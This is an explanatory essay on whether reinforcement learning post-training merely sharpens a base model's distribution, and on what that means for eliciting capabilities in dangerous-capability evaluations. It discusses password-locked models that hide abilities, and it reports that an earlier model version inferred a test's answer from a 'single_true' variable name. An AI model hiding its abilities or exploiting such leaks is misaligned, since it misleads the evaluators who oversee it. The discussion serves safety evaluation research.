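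Akgül and colleagues suggest a way to find the right tokens with less compute. They train only at uncertain positions, using a few hundred base-model answers sorted by whether the final answer was correct, and report results that match or beat full reinforcement learning. If this holds up, reinforcement learning may use more compute than these gains require. Their method still needs the correct answers, though, so it relies on information that sharpening by likelihood does not use.

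Token replacement also solved more problems than either model alone when it had many attempts:

| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.26 | 31.02 | 61.64 |
| GRPO | 19.77 | 39.41 | 61.40 |
| token replacement | 18.98 | 41.69 | 67.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.77 | 38.64 | 68.33 |
| GRPO | 28.32 | 50.10 | 66.82 |
| token replacement | 27.16 | 51.69 | 72.50 |

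For the 4B model, token replacement's lead over GRPO at 256 attempts is statistically significant (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model is not quite significant (−0.3 to 10.7). Mixing whole answers from the two models, with 92% from GRPO, reached only 61.45%. GRPO's better token choices are therefore possible without its loss of variety. Comparing by number of attempts ignores the extra computation token replacement needs to run both models at every step.

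None of this rules out a power of whole sequences, which can also change the top token. The length of the answers gives another test. As α rises, the average total log-probability of a response under the base model changes at a rate equal to the variance of that log-probability, so the average never falls. If the GRPO model were a power of its base, its answers would therefore need an average total log-probability under the base model at least as high as that of the base model's own answers. But the GRPO model's answers are twice as long, so their log-probability per token would have to be, on average, at most half as far below zero. This is possible for very predictable text, but it is a demanding condition, and scoring both sets of answers with the base model would test it.

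### Does longer training add abilities?

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning can add abilities if it continues long enough. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved some tasks the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it made. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the result concerns what further training adds. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides may be right about different stages of training, because early training exploits answers the model already favours and may narrow its range, while prolonged training explores more and can widen it.

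An overall score can hide newly solvable problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more of the previously solvable problems were lost, so overall pass@256 did not show the gain. Luck explains part of the apparent gain, since a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Luck is a less likely explanation for another result, in which updating the model only on problems with no correct answers in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

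*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues the opposite, that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base distribution contains. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) models a solution in two stages, choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. It proves conditions under which training widens the set of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, and others under which training narrows it.

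### Combining skills

A stricter test is whether a model that has learned two skills separately can learn to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning teaches this. The ability carried over to a second task in which the model had learned the individual skills but had not been trained with reinforcement learning to combine them. They found that next-token training on the same data had neither effect.

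*Composition-RL* (2026), which joins existing problems so that the answer to one feeds into the next, found a similar effect with ordinary mathematics. Compared with training on the original problems, training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part ones from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on a number game called Countdown could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, but remained weak at one kind of deeply nested expression.

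Other experiments found narrower effects. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part chains of algebra problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement, although the model could do the individual steps. One possible reason is that RLVR gives no reward if the model never completes a chain. The paper notes that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills did not reliably help with problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

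Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new, since every successful case starts from skills the model already had. Whether a trained model is a power of its base doesn't depend on that definition. Two powers of the same base can differ only in α, so if both trained models were powers, the choice of training problems could only make one sharper than the other. *Composition-RL* trains two versions of the same model, one of them on two-part problems. If the two versions order any pair of responses to the same prompt differently by probability, at most one version can be a power of the base.

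### Gains from random rewards

Some evidence strongly suggests that post-training draws on abilities the base model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model or from the training procedure.

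According to *Spurious Rewards*, GRPO's cap on the size of each update biases training towards behaviour that is already common, even when the rewards are random. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such behaviour is reasoning by writing code, which tends to go with correct answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90%. If code and ordinary prose were the only two outcomes, raising their probabilities to a power of about 3.5 would produce that change. This resembles answer-level sharpening, applied to strategies instead of answers.

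The effect depends on the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. This may be because the Qwen model had seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards push the model towards recalling memorized answers.

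The review's third explanation is that stronger models gain because they are already capable, and it cites gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training on random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's predictions are, which would make it a form of sharpening. The studies used different prompts and settings, so the cause is still unclear. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that even when the problems were strings of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

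Because training with random rewards also raises MATH500 accuracy, a rise in accuracy is poor evidence of new reasoning in this model. Training with correct rewards may still work differently. Its extra 7.7 points could come from new reasoning steps, better selection among existing ones, or both.

### Refusals, names and chat format

Post-training also changes behaviour that has little to do with reasoning. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their chat versions and found that their predictions were nearly the same at most positions. Most of the differences were in style, such as connecting phrases and safety disclaimers. But a few tokens can determine the whole reply, as they can in reasoning.

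An assistant's name is a clear example of something a power cannot produce. Suppose a base model answers "What is your name?" with "I'm Anna" one time in 10,000, and with the name its developer will later choose one time in a trillion. If post-training makes the second reply more likely than the first, it has reversed the order of two complete responses, whereas a power would preserve it. These numbers are hypothetical, because a limited search found no measurement of how likely a base model is to introduce itself as a particular assistant or to write a complete refusal.

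Zhang and colleagues measured something similar for chat format. They gave the base model a prompt laid out as a conversation, with markers showing that it was the assistant's turn. Among the answers with replacements, the base model's most likely first token was "Assistant" in 42.8%, as though it were continuing the template, and "To" in another 51.5%. GRPO replaced both with "Alright" every time.

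Refusals are harder to classify because their length affects their probability. Suppose a base model gives a short stock refusal to some harmless request with probability 10⁻⁶, while each of its full answers has probability 10⁻³⁰. The refusal is rare overall but far more likely than any single full answer, so for α above about 1.25, the power distribution would produce refusals more often than answers. A chat model that refuses dangerous requests could therefore look like a power of its base if we considered only those requests. Its full answers to harmless requests are better evidence that it is not one.

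Sharpening could cut the unrelated text that Llama 3.1 405B Base added after naming the president, but it does not specifically favor stopping where the answer is complete. Post-training can reward complete answers that end there.

### What a prompt can bring out

Defenders of the sharpening view can reply that a suitable prompt brings out much of this behaviour without any training. Lin and colleagues made base models act much like chat models by giving them a system prompt and as few as three example conversations. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that a base model forced to begin with a refusal phrase usually goes on to refuse. According to Zhang and colleagues, Sophie Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning with short openings taken from training data, including "Alright"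 for Qwen3.

This is good evidence that the base model can produce the behaviour. It also implies that the behaviour is not the base model's default and that something other than likelihood has to select it. Suppose a base model continues a request like a forum thread 90% of the time and like an assistant 10% of the time. A prompt that raises the odds of the assistant style by a factor of 81 reverses these shares. Like the reward in the first example, the prompt multiplies the weight of one kind of response, and a person has to know which kind to ask for.

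Prompts also have limits. The word "Alright" left 65% of GRPO's gain on AIME unexplained. Token replacement also solved eight problems that neither model solved in 16 attempts. On those problems, "Alright" produced only two correct answers in 128 tries, compared with 12 for token replacement, though Zhang and colleagues picked the problems because token replacement had solved them. Example conversations can also add information that the base model lacked, such as the assistant's name, rather than only bringing out what was already there.

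Training can make the effect of a prompt permanent. Gkountouras and colleagues trace this technique to earlier work on context distillation, and their self-distillation method applies it to a prompt that includes a solution. After training on 83 mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on GPQA rose from 43.9% to 48.9%. A model trained this way is closer to its base with a built-in prompt than to a power of its base.

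## What do these results mean for testing what a model can do?

A test score depends on both the model and how the tester runs it. With the same weights (the numbers learned in training), Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves about half of MATH500 with ordinary sampling and about three quarters with power sampling. Researchers use the term "capability elicitation" for trying to find the best performance a model can give.

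Elicitation matters most in dangerous-capability assessments, which developers and governments use to test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. If testers elicit too little, they may judge a model harmless, and its developer may release it with weak safeguards. Someone else may later elicit capabilities that the testers missed.

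The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its protocol, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists common techniques for eliciting a model's abilities, such as prompts that encourage planning, tools like a command line, and choosing the best of several answers. Testers can also put the model inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through many steps, or have several copies criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

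### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model's score is a lower bound on its capability, because it shows only tasks the model has solved. Deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound on what it could do if someone else used it.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how testers might get an upper bound. A red team is hired to attack the system in place of the people who might misuse it. The team's best result is an upper bound if the team is at least as capable as those people. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and would probably be more skilled. The upper bound therefore depends on a comparison of labour and skill, which testers can't get from a test score.

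The comparison holds only for a fixed deployment. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as techniques improve and respond if the results get worse. It can't do this once the weights are public, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. Power sampling is one technique that arrived late, since Karan and Du published their sampler 13 months after Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in September 2024.

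Even with a fixed technique, repeated failures give only a weak upper bound on a model's success rate. A tester who sees 100 failures in a row can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%. But a model with a rate just under 3% would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts.

### The argument from power sampling

If a base model scores far higher with a better sampler, its ordinary score was a loose lower bound on what it can do. Power sampling needs no training data, reward or further training, so anyone with the weights could raise the score, using about nine times the tokens by Karan and Du's estimate. The faster sampler from Ji and colleagues also shortens the wait. The MCMC sampler has to read token probabilities and restart from the middle of a text. A customer of a hosted model may not be able to do both, so the argument applies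 mainly to models with public weights.

The argument is sound, but testers may have missed less than the headline gains suggest. Most of the gain on MATH500 comes from lowering the temperature, so a tester who already did that would have underestimated Qwen2.5-Math-7B by only 5.8 points. On GPQA, no sampling method that Talwar and colleagues tried beat low-temperature sampling by more than 1.4 points for any of their three models.

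The evidence also comes from fairly small models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and mostly from mathematics, programming and science questions. Qwen3.5-9B is probably the most capable model in these comparisons, and power sampling with a single chain lowered two of its three scores. These results give little reason to expect a large gain on a leading model, though nobody can rule that out without testing such a model.

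### Long tasks, laboratory work and refusals

Some dangerous-capability tests have a model act as an agent over many steps, and likelihood may be a poor guide to success there. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.077, the average for Tomihari and Sato's power samples on MATH500. The run's total log-probability is −3,850, so a short message giving up would be far more likely than any one successful run. The exact power distribution would favour giving up, even if practical samplers seldom produced that message.

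MCMC also has to rewrite the model's output from a random point. In an agent task, this would require restoring every file and running process to its state at that point. A tester can do this on a simulated computer by saving snapshots, but not in a real laboratory, where a finished experiment cannot be undone.

Several biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the most capable model OpenAI has broadly released, focus on tacit knowledge. People learn this knowledge by doing laboratory work and seldom write it down, so a model trained on text may assign the right answer a lower probability than a common mistake. A limited search found no published experiment that tests whether sharpening helps with such questions.

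Sharpening doesn't undo safety training either, and it can make a model refuse more often because refusals are usually short. It also works badly if a model has learned to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models that show a capability only if the prompt contains a password. Suppose that, without the password, such a model writes a weak answer 95% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time. The power distribution at α = 2 lowers the correct answer's probability from 5% to 0.3%. Greenblatt and colleagues note that simple prompts often fail to bring out a model's full capability, and they study fine-tuning as a more robust method.

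### Why a test of the base model does not bound a tuned one

Training may also raise a model's score above what power sampling gets from its base model. If every tuned model were a power of its base, the best power-sampled score over all values of α would be a ceiling on what training could achieve, apart from sampling error. A developer could then measure the effect of reinforcement learning before doing any.

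But reinforcement learning can add gains that power sampling does not recover. GRPO beat power sampling by less than one point in one comparison on MATH500, but by more than 13 points in one of the AIME tests by Zhang and colleagues. Because the gap varies this much, a tester can't account for it by adding a fixed safety margin to the base model's score. The right margin for a dangerous task could be larger or smaller than for school mathematics.

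People who have the weights can also train the model. Talwar and colleagues trained their models towards the power distribution on a single Nvidia H200 processor. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that more efficient training could make it easier to develop models for harmful purposes, but consider this risk common to such research and smaller than the benefits.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, partly accounts for this. Its testers should fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release the weights, and opening an existing model to fine-tuning can trigger a new assessment. But when OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model that was below its High threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. That exception matters because GRPO training nearly doubled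 Qwen3-4B-Base's AIME score.

### Prompting, repeated attempts and fine-tuning

Prompting needs only ordinary access to a model and can have surprisingly large effects. On AIME, forcing one base model to begin its answer with "Alright" improved its performance more than power sampling did. However, someone has to find the right prompt, and a prompt that works for one model may not help another.

Repeated sampling is most useful when the person running the model can recognise a success. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of attempts. By Karan and Du's estimate, nine attempts use about as many tokens as one power-sampled answer, and they include at least one success 61% of the time. Power sampling would have to raise the success rate from 10% to 61% to do as well. A program can often check whether code works, so a model's single-attempt score on coding tasks may badly understate what a persistent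 user could achieve with the model. If checking an answer takes weeks of laboratory work, the accuracy of one answer matters more, and voting or sharpening could be worth the extra tokens.

Fine-tuning can change which answers a model is likely to give, including where it refuses or underperforms. It requires suitable examples or a reward, and it may teach the model something new instead of revealing an existing ability, which makes the result harder to interpret as a measurement of the original model. It is still the relevant test if the people we are concerned about could fine-tune the model too.

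Redwood Research compares fine-tuning for a specific capability with prompting a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Developers can reuse one helpful-only model for many tests. Fine-tuning for each capability takes more work, but it can remove underperformance that general training missed. Neither method relies on more likely answers being better.

### Current practice

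OpenAI's framework requires tests that approximate everything an adversary could extract from the model. Testers should use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving.

OpenAI tried different prompts and scaffolds on GPT-6 Astra, and it warns that further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more capability. Four of its biology tests used a version of the model that sometimes refused, so OpenAI also calculated each of those scores with every refusal counted as a success. The table gives the scores as percentages, with the thresholds OpenAI set from human experts' performance.

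| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.78 | 63.11 |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54 | 41.36 | 45.37 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 63.33 | 90.00 |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4 | 48.44 | 63.46 |

The adjustment changes the conclusion for tacit knowledge. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16. It would have needed to answer 10 of those 16 correctly to reach the threshold. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it only removes the effect of refusals, and a better prompt or sampler might also correct some of the wrong answers. On published protocols, Astra stays 8.6 points below the threshold even after the adjustment, which is stronger evidence of a limit but not proof.

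For more advanced biological design, OpenAI tested both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version and reported the better result. The helpful-only version did better at predicting whether coronaviruses could enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) but worse at predicting the effects of protein mutations (0.35 against 0.40). Removing safeguards doesn't guarantee a higher score, so testing both versions makes sense.

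Scores can also be too high. OpenAI is retiring a test in which the model had to find the one protein among five that would bind to a target. The testers didn't tell the model that there was only one, but some earlier versions of Astra inferred this from the phrase "single_true" in a variable name. A score is a valid lower bound on an ability only if the successes come from the ability the test is meant to measure.

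When testers cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, its developer can still act as though the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. By the model's release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have them.

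AISI's protocol for running reliable elicitation experiments includes choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test answers out of the training data and recording failures as well as successes. AISI also considers which techniques different malicious actors could use, given their technical skill, expertise and computing power. By that standard, power sampling is a realistic technique for someone who has the model's weights and can run published code.

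Two reports suggest that practice still falls short of these aims. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent review of company policies, gives one developer's framework 50% for showing that its elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. The framework lists prompting, fine-tuning and agent tools, but offers no evidence that these are enough.

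Neither the evaluation rules in OpenAI's framework nor AISI's summary of its protocol specifies how many attempts a model should get at each task. A score is hard to compare with an attacker's likely results unless the tester reports the number of attempts, the temperature and the rule for choosing an answer.

A limited search in October 2026 found no published safety assessment that used power sampling. This omission probably matters little where testers already combine low temperatures with many attempts and fine-tuning. If testers have sampled a base model with public weights only once per question at temperature 1, the existing results are a good reason to test it again, starting with a lower temperature.
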